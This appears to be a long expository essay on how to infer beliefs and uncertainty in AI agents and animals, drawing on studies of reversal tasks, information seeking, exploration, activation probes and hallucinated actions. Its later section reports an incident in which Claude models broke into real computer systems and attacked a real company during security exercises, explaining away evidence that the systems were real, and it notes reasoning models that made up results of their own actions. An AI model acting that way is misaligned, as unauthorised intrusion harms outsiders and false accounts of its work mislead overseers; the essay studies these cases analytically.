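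Training a model on human choices does not guarantee that it will adjust as people do. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) examined Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. When Centaur made its own choices in a reversal task, it moved away from the previously better option only weakly on average, and in some runs it did not move away at all.

People and models can also stick with a goal for too long. In one task from *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, players filled fishing nets with animals and could abandon one net for a more promising one. GPT-5 stuck with its current net more than people did and so filled fewer nets on average, although it chose just as well when it switched. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like people.

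### When a tool stops working

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, ran a reversal test on agents with tools. The main version gave each agent three groups of scheduling tools that did the same job but had different names. Only one group worked at a time, and calls to the others returned a bare failure message. The working group changed without warning during a session of up to 90 turns. Ye saved the sessions partway through and continued each one in three branches. In the first, the working group stayed the same. In the second, it switched back to a group that had worked earlier, and in the third, it switched to a group that had never worked. The percentages below are the share of turns on which the agent completed its task in the first branch.

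| | No change | Return to an earlier group | Switch to a new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 performed best, but partly by calling several groups at once. After the working group changed back to an earlier one, only about half of GPT-5.5's calls went to it, the same share as when nothing had changed. This looks like hedging, which makes the agent's choices harder to interpret, because an agent that tries several groups can reach the working one without any belief about which one works. A turn still counted as complete when the agent made extra calls, so hedging did not lower its completion rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro more often committed to one group, and then failed when that group stopped working.

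Ye then added a short instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to change groups after a failure. The score for this part is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change, so a share of one half after each of two changes gives 0.25. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. The other two models barely improved. GPT-5.5 could evidently recognise a failure and respond to it, but it did not settle on the working tools without the instruction. As with the worthless tokens, following a stated rule is weaker evidence than finding the right response without one.

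### Having an ability and using it

An agent that fails to adjust may be unable to do better, or it may have an ability it isn't using. Hershberger checked which was the case in his final trials, with the tracking device off.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* builds a similar check into its measure. The researchers test each skill that a task requires on its own, and calculate how well the model would do if it used those skills fully. They then compare this with what the model actually does:

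goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of skills − random result)

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. Suppose random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of the model's skills would give 18 cm, and its actual towers average 17 cm. The model then scores 2/3, because it gains 2 cm of a possible 3 cm over random choice. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

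Most of the models scored below 1. They often took too few measurements when finding a height was only one step in the task. A single measurement of an 8 cm block was typically off by about 0.8 cm, but the average of sixteen would be off by only about 0.2 cm. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their skills. The researchers tested models from early 2025 but left out reasoning models because these models often made up the results of their own actions.

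Psychologists who study rats use "goal-directed" in a different sense. A rat that presses out of well-practised habit could get as much food as its abilities allow, and would score 1 until the food lost its value. The measure shows how much of its ability an agent uses, which helps explain failures in other tests, but it can't replace a devaluation test.

### Changing what others believe

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested plans with several steps. Their agents had to give characters in a simulated building certain beliefs by moving people and objects, without talking to anyone. For example, an agent could make Liam falsely believe that an apple is in the kitchen by bringing him there while the apple is there, sending him out, and then moving the apple to the lobby.

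GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than the human participants. The researchers also turned each task into questions about a finished story, such as where Liam thinks the apple is. In the tasks that involved false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the questions correctly for 84% of the tasks but achieved only 34% of the goals by acting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 81% on answering and 48% on acting. GPT-5 did about equally well on both, with 77% and 80%.

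The gap for the first two models means that their good answers about what other people believe were a poor guide to what the models could do with that information. It does not show that the models failed to believe their own answers, because an agent can answer each question separately but has to achieve every part of a goal at once.

The agents in this experiment did different things depending on which belief they had to produce, whereas a plover that learns which people are harmless changes only the timing of its broken-wing display. The more capable agents often chose well, which is some evidence that they can use information about who has seen what for different ends. However, the instructions stated each goal outright, and a model could have learned a rule such as "send the person away before moving the object" from the many published stories about false beliefs. Slater and colleagues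 accept that shortcuts might explain the results. They also found that the models' success varied more than people's between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception, which suggests that the models may have relied more on the wording.

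## Seeking information as evidence of uncertainty

Someone about to catch a train checks the timetable if they are unsure of the time, but probably not if they take the same train every day. If an animal or agent checks before choosing mainly when it lacks information, it seems to register that it doesn't know something. This behavior would be evidence of how strongly it believes something, as well as of what it believes.

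### When looking is worth the cost

Suppose a prize worth 10 is in one of two boxes, and a player may open only one. Looking inside first costs 1 but reveals where the prize is, so it guarantees 10 − 1, or 9. A player who is 70% sure that the prize is in the left box can expect 0.7 × 10, or 7, from opening it without looking. A player who is 95% sure can expect 9.5, so looking would lower the expected return to 9.

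The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do if it learns something before choosing:

value of information = expected result of the best choice after learning − expected result of the best choice now

Before subtracting its cost, looking is worth 3 to the player who is 70% sure and 0.5 to the player who is 95% sure. At 90% it is worth 1, the same as its cost, so a player should look when less confident than that and open a box when more confident. If the prize were worth 100, the player should look at any confidence below 99%.

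Information that could not change the choice is worth nothing. Suppose the player can't look, but can buy a hint that is correct 80% of the time. If the player is 95% sure of the left box and the hint points to the right box, the probability of the left box falls only to about 83%. The player should open the left box whatever the hint is, and so should not pay for it.

Searching is therefore evidence of uncertainty only if a creature searches more when it has less information, and adjusts its searching to the effort required and what it could gain.

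### Searching at random or out of habit

Some programs that learn by trial and error usually pick the option that has done best so far, but with a small fixed probability they pick one at random. A random pick is sometimes an option the program has little information about, but it is just as likely to be one that has failed many times.

Directed exploration favours the options that are least well known. One standard rule, called the upper confidence bound or UCB, gives each option a score and picks the highest:

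score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of choices made so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried the option being scored. Suppose option A has averaged 0.6 over 20 tries and option B has averaged 0.5 over 2 tries. Their scores are about 1.16 and 2.26, so the rule picks B.

An agent may also search out of habit, whether or not it is uncertain. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, point out that many agents explore in a fixed way. For example, ChatGPT's Deep Research tool always asks one round of clarifying questions before it searches, and the coding agent SWE-agent starts by reading through the existing code. These habits are sensible, but if an agent reads the code before every edit, we can't tell from its reading when it is unsure what the code contains. An experimenter could test for such a habit by giving the agent the information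 beforehand and seeing whether it still checks.

### Monkeys that look into tubes

Psychologists have run much the same test on animals. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes how Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter gave chimpanzees and orangutans a choice of two opaque tubes, one with food hidden inside. Apes that had seen where the food went chose more or less immediately, while the others bent down to look into the tubes first.

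Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, tested ten macaques with four tubes, one of which contained food. On some trials the experimenter put a finger into only the tube with the food, which made its location obvious. On others she put her fingers into all four, which left the location ambiguous. The monkeys looked more often when looking helped them find the food. They looked before choosing on 82% of the ambiguous trials and 44% of the obvious ones. When they chose without looking, they found the food 99% of the time on obvious trials but only about 25% of the time on ambiguous trials, as expected from guessing.

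One monkey, Yubisashi, looked on 89% of obvious trials and 94% of ambiguous ones. A rule of always looking would explain this, so its behaviour is not evidence that it registered any difference in what it knew.

The researchers also made it harder to look by lowering the tubes. With the less attractive food, this reduced looking from 92% to 73% of ambiguous trials and from 56% to 29% of obvious ones. Offering better food had no consistent effect on how often the group looked, although it should have made looking more worthwhile. Subias and colleagues report that great apes in earlier studies looked more when the food was better.

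A simpler explanation of such results is that an ape goes to the food if it has seen it and otherwise searches until it finds it. This is a good objection to the claim that apes think about their own ignorance, but a much weaker one to the claim that they have beliefs about food, because an ape following this strategy still has to act on any information it has about where the food is.

A learned cue would be a more serious problem. A monkey might learn that looking helps whenever the experimenter touches all the tubes, without thinking the food is anywhere in particular. Subias and colleagues reasoned that if so, making it harder to look should affect both kinds of trial equally. The group as a whole roughly fit that prediction, but five monkeys looked less only when the food's location was obvious, and the drop was statistically significant for three of them.

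A stricter test is whether an animal looks for the particular information it lacks. Jordan, Allritz and colleagues (2025), in *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys*, used cups with two compartments, one visible from above and the other from below. The monkeys peeked more when the cups were opaque. But in a follow-up that kept them from peeking too early, what they had missed made no significant difference to whether they looked from above or below. Jordan and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which four out of five capuchins always searched, whether or not they had seen where the food went. Those monkeys had a lot of search training, which may have taught them to search whenever they saw the apparatus. Developers can easily train a language model agent to search in a given situation too, even when it already has the information.

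### Models with a search tool

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models 400 trivia questions. They measured each model's confidence in its answers in two ways, by asking the model and by using its token probabilities. In a separate conversation, they asked the same questions but offered a search tool. They told the model in the prompt that the tool would give reliably correct answers and that it should use the tool only if it was unsure.

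Models can reasonably differ in how confident they need to be to answer without searching. The researchers therefore sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and checked whether each model searched less often in the groups where it was more confident. A score of +1 means searching never became more common as confidence rose, and a score of 0 means there was no such pattern. Most scores were positive but well below 1. Scores were close to 0 for Mistral Small based on its stated confidence, and for Llama 3.1 8B based on confidence measured from token probabilities. Models often failed to search even when their measured confidence was near zero.

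A model that always searched first would search equally often in all ten groups, so the positive scores count against that explanation. But a model could also score positively by following another simple rule, such as searching whenever a question mentions something obscure, because its confidence will usually be lower on those questions. Researchers could separate obscurity from low confidence by using obscure questions that the model reliably answers correctly. The score also doesn't measure the size of the effect. A model whose rate of searching rose steadily from 1% to 10% as its confidence fell would score as well as one whose rate rose from 1% to 90%.

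The low scores are also hard to interpret. Pal and colleagues, who also ran betting and user-challenge experiments, accept that their methods may not measure the confidence a model acts on. They also think models may have no fixed confidence of this kind. *MIRROR* (2026) similarly found that models that could judge their own strengths better than chance still failed to act on this knowledge in 56.2% of cases in subjects where they were weak.

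The trivia experiment did nothing to discourage searching, apart from an instruction to search sparingly. In Ding and colleagues' version of the box problem, each look reduces the prize by a fixed fraction. If there are two boxes and each look reduces the prize by a tenth, a player should look when less than 90% confident about which box holds the prize, as in the example above. A small model, Qwen3-8B, could follow the best strategy when the researchers told it how likely each box was to contain the prize.

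Trivia questions were harder because the probabilities had to come from the model. Its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. The researchers used the model's past accuracy to correct its stated confidence, which reduced the average error to about 3 points. With the corrected confidence in its prompt, the model made better decisions about when to search. An agent may therefore search at the wrong times because its confidence is wrong, even if it acts sensibly on that confidence. However, using probabilities that someone else supplies shows only that the model can do the calculation, not that it had degrees of belief of its own.

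### Trying too few options

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model choose among buttons with different average rewards. Each model made 50 choices and could see its earlier results. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried only four on average, and the larger two about six and a half. They tried hardly any new buttons after the first ten choices. When the researchers stopped the models from reasoning in writing, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons.

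The largest model often failed to press the right button even after working out which one it was. When the researchers asked it to calculate the UCB scores and then act on them, it identified the right button 87% of the time. But when its calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In another 58% of those cases, it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried, although an untried one scored higher.

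When the researchers had the models try every button once at the start, the largest model did much better, performing almost as well as the UCB rule. A model that tries everything first may be following a fixed rule like this, so we can't conclude that it is tracking which buttons it knows least about. The researchers also increased exploration by giving a model an extra reward in training each time it tried a new button. Such training could teach a model to try new things even when it had nothing useful to learn.

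These were small models, but stronger ones also sometimes stop exploring early. In the main task from *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, players chose which of six potions to brew and tried to discover its recipe. They had 144 free attempts, followed by a surprise test on all six potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the free attempts, largely by repeating a recipe they had already found, but did much worse on the test. People tried a wider range of potions, although nobody paid them to learn the recipes. Gemini 2.5 Pro also explored widely and got nearly everything right on the test.

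GPT-5's behaviour doesn't show that it failed to register which recipes it didn't know. If it was trying to brew as many potions as possible and did not expect a test, it had little reason to learn the other recipes. People may have explored more because they wanted to learn the recipes, not because they were more aware of what they didn't know. As in Bennett's examples, we can't infer a belief from a search without some idea of what the searcher wants. An agent could also sample widely by following a rule such as "make each potion in turn". People and Gemini did sometimes cycle through the potions in a fixed order.

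### Questions that no search can answer

An agent that tracks what it doesn't know should also recognise when searching is pointless. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked twelve leading models whether a share price would be higher after ten trading days. Each model could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal told the models in the prompt that the search tool could not return information about future events, so searching had essentially no value.

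The models answered 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54% of the time when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators. The panel did not help them predict. Aggarwal scored their answers by squared loss, a proper scoring rule, and their average loss was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time.

Aggarwal then used questions about cryptocurrency prices to test whether it mattered if the figures were true. With a few basic figures, the models answered 24.5% of the time. A full panel of figures raised this to 37.6%. When Aggarwal replaced every figure in the full panel with one from the wrong date, the models still answered 36.8% of the time.

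That comparison alone doesn't show that the models ignored the evidence, because they had no way to detect the substitution. A person given a convincing forged weather report would also act on it. It is more telling that real indicators made the models much more willing to answer a question that those indicators could not settle.

Even so, answering may not show that a model thought it knew what would happen. The models had to include a probability in each answer, and these probabilities stayed close to 50%, which is hardly a claim to know. Their average distance from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points as Aggarwal added the evidence. The panel may have changed what the models took the client to want without making them much more confident. When Aggarwal told the models to decide first whether the question could be answered, they said 90% of the time that it could not, and then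 almost never answered it. They could evidently make this judgement when asked, but often did not act on it otherwise.

Models also differed widely around the averages. In the cryptocurrency test, three models answered nearly every time and four never did, regardless of the information they were given. A fixed rule about forecasting prices could explain the behavior of all seven. Three Claude models accounted for most of the panel's effect. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, answered 4.2% of the time with basic figures and 62.5% with the full panel.

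A model that always searched first would also have looked cautious, because Aggarwal counted a search as not answering. To catch models that refused everything, Aggarwal added questions that could be answered from the panel, such as whether an indicator was above a certain number. The models answered almost all of these, nearly always correctly. But the word "will" appeared in all the unpredictable questions and none of the answerable ones, so a model could have separated them perfectly by declining any question with that word.

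Aggarwal checked for this kind of shortcut in a small model he had trained to decline unpredictable questions. He gave it new questions, some of which were about the future but had definite answers, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes' time would ring before the hour. Others were about the past but had no answer the model could work out, such as how a covered die had landed. The model answered 95.8% of the questions about the future and declined all of those about the past. It was therefore not just declining questions about the future, although words such as "covered" may have helped it identify which questions to decline.

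### Searching a simulated kitchen

*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, as controllers of a simulated robot. The robot had to complete tasks in kitchens where it could not initially see everything it needed to know. In one task, it had to turn cubes over to find marks on their hidden faces before putting them in the right bins. The models had to decide when they knew enough, and then press a button to submit the result.

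The best model succeeded in only 24% of its attempts. The models the researchers tested could carry out most of the required actions when they were given the hidden information and their physical skills were tested separately. The agents often failed because they stopped exploring and decided before seeing the evidence they needed.

These mistakes suggest that the agents weren't following a rule of always searching everything first, since that rule would have prevented many of them. The agents may have wrongly believed they knew enough, but there are other possible explanations. They had at most 200 moves, and an attempt that ended without a submission counted as a failure, so an agent running out of moves would do better to submit a guess than to keep looking. The software also kept only the two most recent sets of camera images in the agent's record, so an agent could lose earlier evidence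 that it hadn't described in writing.

Forgetting is less likely to explain every failure of this kind. When GPT-5.1-Thinking moved towards known dead ends in Arghal and colleagues' partly hidden grid world, its written reasoning was mostly about its current position and largely left out what it had already done.

Success in the kitchens would not be conclusive either, because Liu and colleagues produced 5,000 successful demonstrations with scripts that explored in a fixed way, for example by opening the nearest cupboards first until they found the target. A better test of whether an agent tracks what it knows would resemble the macaque experiment. Researchers could put labels on the undersides of mugs, show the agent some of the labels beforehand, and count how often it turns over each kind of mug. They could then increase the number of moves needed to turn over a mug, and see whether the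 labels the agent was shown are the first ones it stops checking.

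## Systematic errors as evidence of a mistaken picture of the surroundings

A robot that sorts cubes by their hidden marks can put one in the wrong bin because it guessed, with no view about the mark, or because it took the hidden face to be blank when there was a mark on it. In the second case the robot misrepresented its surroundings, which only something that can represent them can do.

Some errors are evidence of belief, and they can be better evidence than success. When an agent clicks a button that is on the page, the button's label may explain the click, since it is in the text the agent has just received. That can't explain a click on a button that isn't there. One possible explanation is that the agent believed the page had such a button.

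### How a state can be false

Fred Dretske's "Misrepresentation" (1986) begins with natural signs, such as smoke, which is a sign of fire. When there is smoke without fire, the smoke isn't a sign of fire on that occasion, so it can't be a false one. A fuel gauge can be wrong because its function is to indicate how much fuel is in the tank, and it keeps that function even when the needle sticks at "full" while the tank empties. On Dretske's account, a state misrepresents when it has the function of indicating something and fails to do so. Engineers gave the gauge its function, so Dretske looked for states that get theirs from evolution or learning.

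He considered bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets point them towards magnetic north and so downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. Someone with a bar magnet can steer them up into that water. The magnets may then be misrepresenting where the safe water is. But their function may be only to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, in which case they are working perfectly and the bacteria die because the field no longer points towards safe water.

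Beliefs raise the same difficulty. When Malcolm's dog barks up the oak and the cat is in the maple, we say that the dog falsely believes the cat is in the oak. We could instead credit it with the true belief that the cat is in the oak or some other tree nearby. Almost any error disappears if we make the content broad enough. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the broader content usually has the form "this or that".

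Dretske answered that some creatures can detect the same thing in many ways and learn new ones. A bird might recognise a hawk by its shape, its shadow or another bird's warning call, and later learn further signs. Because the list of signs keeps changing, the bird's alarm can't have the function of indicating any fixed set of them. The signs have the hawk in common, so a bird that flees from a paper kite misrepresents it as a hawk. A coding agent can likewise find out that a file exists from a list of files, a remark by the user or an error message.

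The creature's next actions also narrow down the content of any belief it has, though a critic could still propose a longer list of signs. If Malcolm's dog believed only that the cat was in some nearby tree, it would have no reason to bark at the oak and ignore the maple.

### Four marks of a false belief

Suppose Ana's kitchen clock is an hour slow, and she misses her train. Her mistake has four marks that we can look for in animals and agents:

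- The errors follow from one false content. Ana is an hour late for the train and an hour late for a phone call, and both follow if she took the time to be an hour earlier than it was.
- They fit her goal. What she did would have got her onto the train if the clock had been right.
- They spread to other actions. She tells a neighbour the wrong time and puts lunch in the oven too late.
- They stop when she learns the truth. After seeing the station clock, she also corrects plans that have not yet gone wrong.

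Other kinds of error lack some of these marks. Someone who judges the time by the sun makes noisy errors, arriving early on some days and late on others. Someone with no information about the time will probably ask or allow extra time. A commuter may leave at the usual hour out of habit after the timetable has changed, even though she can tell you the new times. And someone who knows how late it is may choose badly and stay to finish her coffee.

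An observer who is free to choose which false belief to attribute can find one that fits almost any behavior, as with Bennett's eagle and the scream. But suppose an agent on a grid makes eight wrong moves. If each move was equally likely to go in any of three wrong directions, and only one of those directions fits a given false location for the goal, the probability that all eight fit by luck is (1/3)⁸, or about 1 in 6,600. If the observer tries 100 locations, the probability that at least one fits by luck is still at most about 1.5%. With only three wrong moves, however, about four of the 100 locations would fit by luck.

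The marks are evidence of a false belief but don't define one, since stubborn people keep false beliefs after seeing the truth, and some false beliefs affect only one thing a person does.

### Rats that hit the wall and jays that chose the empty hand

In 1908 the psychologists Harvey Carr and John B. Watson described rats that had learned to run through a maze quickly and without errors. When the experimenters shortened some of the alleys, the rats ran straight into the end walls. When the experimenters lengthened the alleys, the rats tried to turn where the openings used to be. Psychologists now call this the "kerplunk" experiment, after the sound of the rats hitting the walls.

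A false belief that the alleys were still their old length would explain both errors, and if the belief had been true, running on would have led to food. But Watson thought the rats had learned a chain of movements in which the feel of each step set off the next. Food had reinforced that chain, so the habit would also have led to food in the old alleys. The rats' eventual adjustment fits both explanations, because hitting a wall could correct a belief or weaken a habit.

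A better test, based on the logic of outcome devaluation, would be to let the rat explore only the shortened alley, starting from the far end, and then put it back at the start of the maze. A rat with a belief about the alley's length could slow down in time on its first run, while a rat that has only a chain of movements should hit the wall, because it has not yet run the chain in the shorter alley.

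Conjuring tricks can give an animal false information without training it to make a particular movement. Elias Garcia-Pelegrin, Alexandra Schnell and colleagues (2021) showed six Eurasian jays three tricks in which food seemed to be in one hand but was in the other. Two of the tricks, which rely on what people expect hands to do, often misled human viewers but not the jays. The third moved the food between the hands too fast to follow easily, and it misled both. A jay that chose the empty hand acted sensibly if it thought the food was there, but it would have made the same choice if it simply followed a rule of choosing the hand where it last saw food.

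In a related experiment by Schnell and colleagues, the experimenter let a jay see one food go under a cup, then secretly swapped it for another. After finding the wrong food, jays were more likely to check that cup again and to look under the other one. If the food was worse than what they had seen, they took longer to eat it and often refused it, although they readily ate the same food when they expected it. The same false content therefore affected searching and eating as well as the choice of a cup. A rule about where to peck doesn't explain why a jay would refuse food it normally accepts.

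### A map decoded from an agent's activations

With a language model, researchers can also look for the false content inside the system. Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, the model they had tested in a grid world. They recorded its activations just before it began to reason about a move. They then trained a probe to take these activations and the coordinates of a cell, and classify the cell as wall, open space, agent or goal. They ran the probe on every cell to get a map of the board, which they could compare with the real one.

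The map was correct for roughly 70% of cells. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, reached no more than about 39%, so the information does not seem to have a simple form. The map marked the goal's cell correctly in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on the size of the board, but it usually marked several neighbouring cells as the goal too. The single most likely cell was the goal on about 80% of the smallest boards and no more than 40% of the largest.

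They then worked out which moves would be best if the decoded map were correct. Suppose the goal is directly to the agent's right, but the map puts it directly above. Moving up would then be the best move according to the map, even though it is wrong on the real board. Across the five board sizes, between 42% and 74% of the agent's wrong moves were best according to the map, with an average of about 58%. The share was 88% on boards with few walls and 37% in mazes, where the agent made the most mistakes.

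We would expect some of this agreement by chance. On an open board, two of the four moves are right whenever the goal lies diagonally from the agent, so a map with the goal in a random place would make about half of random moves look right. In a maze, usually only one move in four is right. By this rough estimate, 88% is well above chance and 37% is not far above it. Comparing the agent's wrong moves with maps decoded from other boards would test this more reliably.

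On every size of board, the agent's moves fitted the real board at least slightly better than they fitted the decoded map, which is another reason for caution. On the smallest boards, 97% of moves were correct for the real board and 90% for the map. If the agent had acted only on what the map contained, its moves should have fitted the map better. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reducing a blurred goal to one cell throws away information the model may use. The model could also look back at the text of the board while it reasons.

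The information in the activations did change during reasoning. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%. A separate probe, trained to read the agent's plan, got the next move right 40% of the time before reasoning and 54% after, compared with 25% for guessing. But it got all of the next four moves right more often before reasoning (13%) than after (9%). The blurred map may therefore be more like an early stage in choosing a move than a picture the agent consults as it acts.

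When a map puts the goal in the wrong place, it is false in a specific way, and many of the wrong moves are consistent with the agent trying to reach the goal at that place. But each map covers a single turn, and the evidence would be stronger if the same misplaced goal explained several errors in a row. To test whether the error affects more than the agent's moves, researchers could ask it for the goal's coordinates, or for the number of steps to the goal, and check whether the answers contain the same mistake as the map. They could then tell the agent the true coordinates and see whether the wrong moves and the wrong answers both stop. They would also have to alter the activations to show that the map causes the moves.

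### Buttons and files that do not exist

Agents also act on things that aren't there. Researchers call this hallucination, and several have tried to separate it from ordinary error. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) distinguishes actions that rest on invented or misperceived information from actions that are merely wrong. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on office software, separates claiming that a file exists when it doesn't from forgetting something that does exist. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes agents that call outdated tools and wrongly assume that the calls worked.

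*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) defines an agent's hallucination as an incorrect "belief" about the state of its environment. If the agent's beliefs are correct, a wrong action counts as a planning error, and ignoring the goal counts as a failure to follow instructions. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The form has "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons but no "Submit" button, and the agent tries to click "Submit" anyway.

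These categories are useful, but putting an error into one of them doesn't show that the agent had a belief. In this example, the user's instruction mentioned a "Submit" button, so the agent may have copied the word without having any belief about the form. Similarly, an agent that says it has created a file has so far only made a false statement. If it then tries to open the file, sends someone a link to it and marks the task as done, the error has spread to other actions. If it creates the file after getting a "not found" message, the error also stops when the agent learns the truth.

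Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied such errors on live websites. At each step, they gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a list of the actions available on the page. Of the model's 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. The most common error was trying to use an element such as "Search", "Explore" or "Find" that the page did not have. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, the model tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, although it could have clicked a link marked "Shop".

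The invented actions fit the model's goal. A false belief that the page has a search box would explain why the model tried to type into one, but so would a habit, because many sites have search boxes and typing into one is usually a good way to start. The model also had the list of real actions in front of it, so if it had a false belief about the page, the list did not correct it.

Aghzal and colleagues also removed the valid element that the model had chosen and ran the step again. The model then invented an action in 38% of cases. In most cases, then, it responded to the change in the list, which is evidence against its having a fixed habit of using certain buttons wherever it is.

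Their probes could predict an invented action before the model had written anything. Given a random invented action and a random valid one, a probe scored the invented one higher about 80% of the time. Changing the activations along a direction a probe had found prevented up to 85% of the invented actions, but it also turned 7% of the valid ones into invented ones. The effect became much weaker when only the format of the list changed.

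Unlike the maps from the grid world, this signal has no known content. It could mean that the model represents the page as having a search box, or equally that nothing on the list suits the model's plan. Using the signal to predict an error therefore doesn't establish that a false belief causes the error. A more direct test would be to ask the model, on the same page, whether there is a search box and how it would look for a different car. The experimenter could then return the message "this page has no search box" and see whether, across all tasks on that page, the model stops trying to use one.

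### Real systems taken for part of an exercise

Much stronger models have made mistakes about their surroundings that lasted for hundreds of actions. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. Anthropic first said that the models had believed the real systems were part of a simulation. In a fuller assessment that September, it regretted making strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

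One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, kept describing the real internet as simulated, and this mistake appeared in many parts of its behaviour. It took real security companies' scanning software for a scripted part of the exercise, and thought a payment service might have a button for simulating payments. Its actions also fit its goal of completing the exercise.

The fourth mark is less clear. Anthropic reran the model from a point where it was about to commit to a harmful plan, and edited the evidence it saw. Signs that the system was real raised the share of reruns in which the model said it was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns with or without these signs. When a tool result stated outright that the machine was on the public internet, the model never went ahead by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked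 for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Perhaps Mythos 5 never believed it was in a simulation and only used the idea as an excuse. It may instead have believed it to some degree. How confident a believer must be before acting differently depends on what is at stake for them, as with the doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. A model that cared little about harm to outsiders might carry on while it thought the system was quite likely to be real, and stop only when it was nearly certain. Anthropic's diagnosis includes both biased reasoning and recklessness.

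The bias was large. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results one at a time, the copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. This doesn't rule out a false belief, since people also explain away evidence against what they would like to be true. There were also weak signs of hidden doubt. In 19% of the 234 actions where the model described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning, tools that translate activations into words gave some indication that the surroundings were real, but the output of such tools can be false.

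An unreleased research model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet and that nearby machines were other competitors' targets. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company. In reruns from that point, it stopped within ten turns only 5.5% of the time, and never when Anthropic replaced the name with a fictional one. It always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement at the start of its reasoning that the situation was real. This is consistent with the model having a false belief and dropping it on learning the truth, but a model that merely continued its own text consistently would also stop after that statement.

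Claude Opus 4.7 provides the clearest evidence, because Anthropic's tests distinguish between two false beliefs it might have had. It attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as that of the exercise's fictional target. When Anthropic questioned it at various points in the record of the exercise, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission. So if it had a false belief, the belief was about permission, not about whether the company was real. Adding a record that showed the company had existed for years made almost no difference. The model continued in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without that record. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and in most of those reruns the model only read. A firm note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

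A false belief about permission predicts this pattern. However, the notice and the note were also prohibitions, and a model that has learned to obey prohibitions might stop without believing anything about permission. When Anthropic asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model answered every time that it did not. It may never have considered the question before then, in which case it was missing information and had not misrepresented anything. A better test would give the model a fact without a prohibition, such as that the organisers have no connection with the company. If the model had falsely believed that the company was part of the exercise, it should then leave the company alone and stop searching the records it has already copied for the exercise's answer.

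## How to test whether an agent acts on the probability it states

Anthropic came to regret inferring Claude's beliefs from what Claude said it believed. A model's statements would be better evidence of its beliefs if the model also acted on them. Suppose a medical model says that a patient has a 60% risk of heart disease. If that is its degree of belief, its decisions about the patient should be consistent with that number. But the number might be plausible text, unconnected to anything the model does.

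A single decision can't show whether a model acts on the probability it states, because whether to treat a patient also depends on how bad the model considers each kind of mistake. Yamin and colleagues therefore look at patterns across many patients.

### Collecting statements and choices

The researchers start with patients whose true condition they know. They describe a patient to the model and ask for the probability that the patient has a particular illness. In a separate conversation, they give the same description and ask for a decision. They separate the two questions because people who have just stated a belief sometimes adjust what they do to fit it, and a model that can read its earlier answer could do the same.

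For each patient, the researchers have the model's stated probability, its choice, and the patient's true condition, which the model is never given. They then check whether a sensible chooser who believed the stated probabilities could have made those choices.

### A nearly rational chooser

A perfectly rational chooser always takes the action with the highest expected value. That standard is too strict, because people and models sometimes choose differently when they see the same case twice. Yamin and colleagues instead describe a chooser who takes each action with some probability, and sets those probabilities to make the following as large as possible:

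sum over actions of (probability of the action × its expected value) − cost

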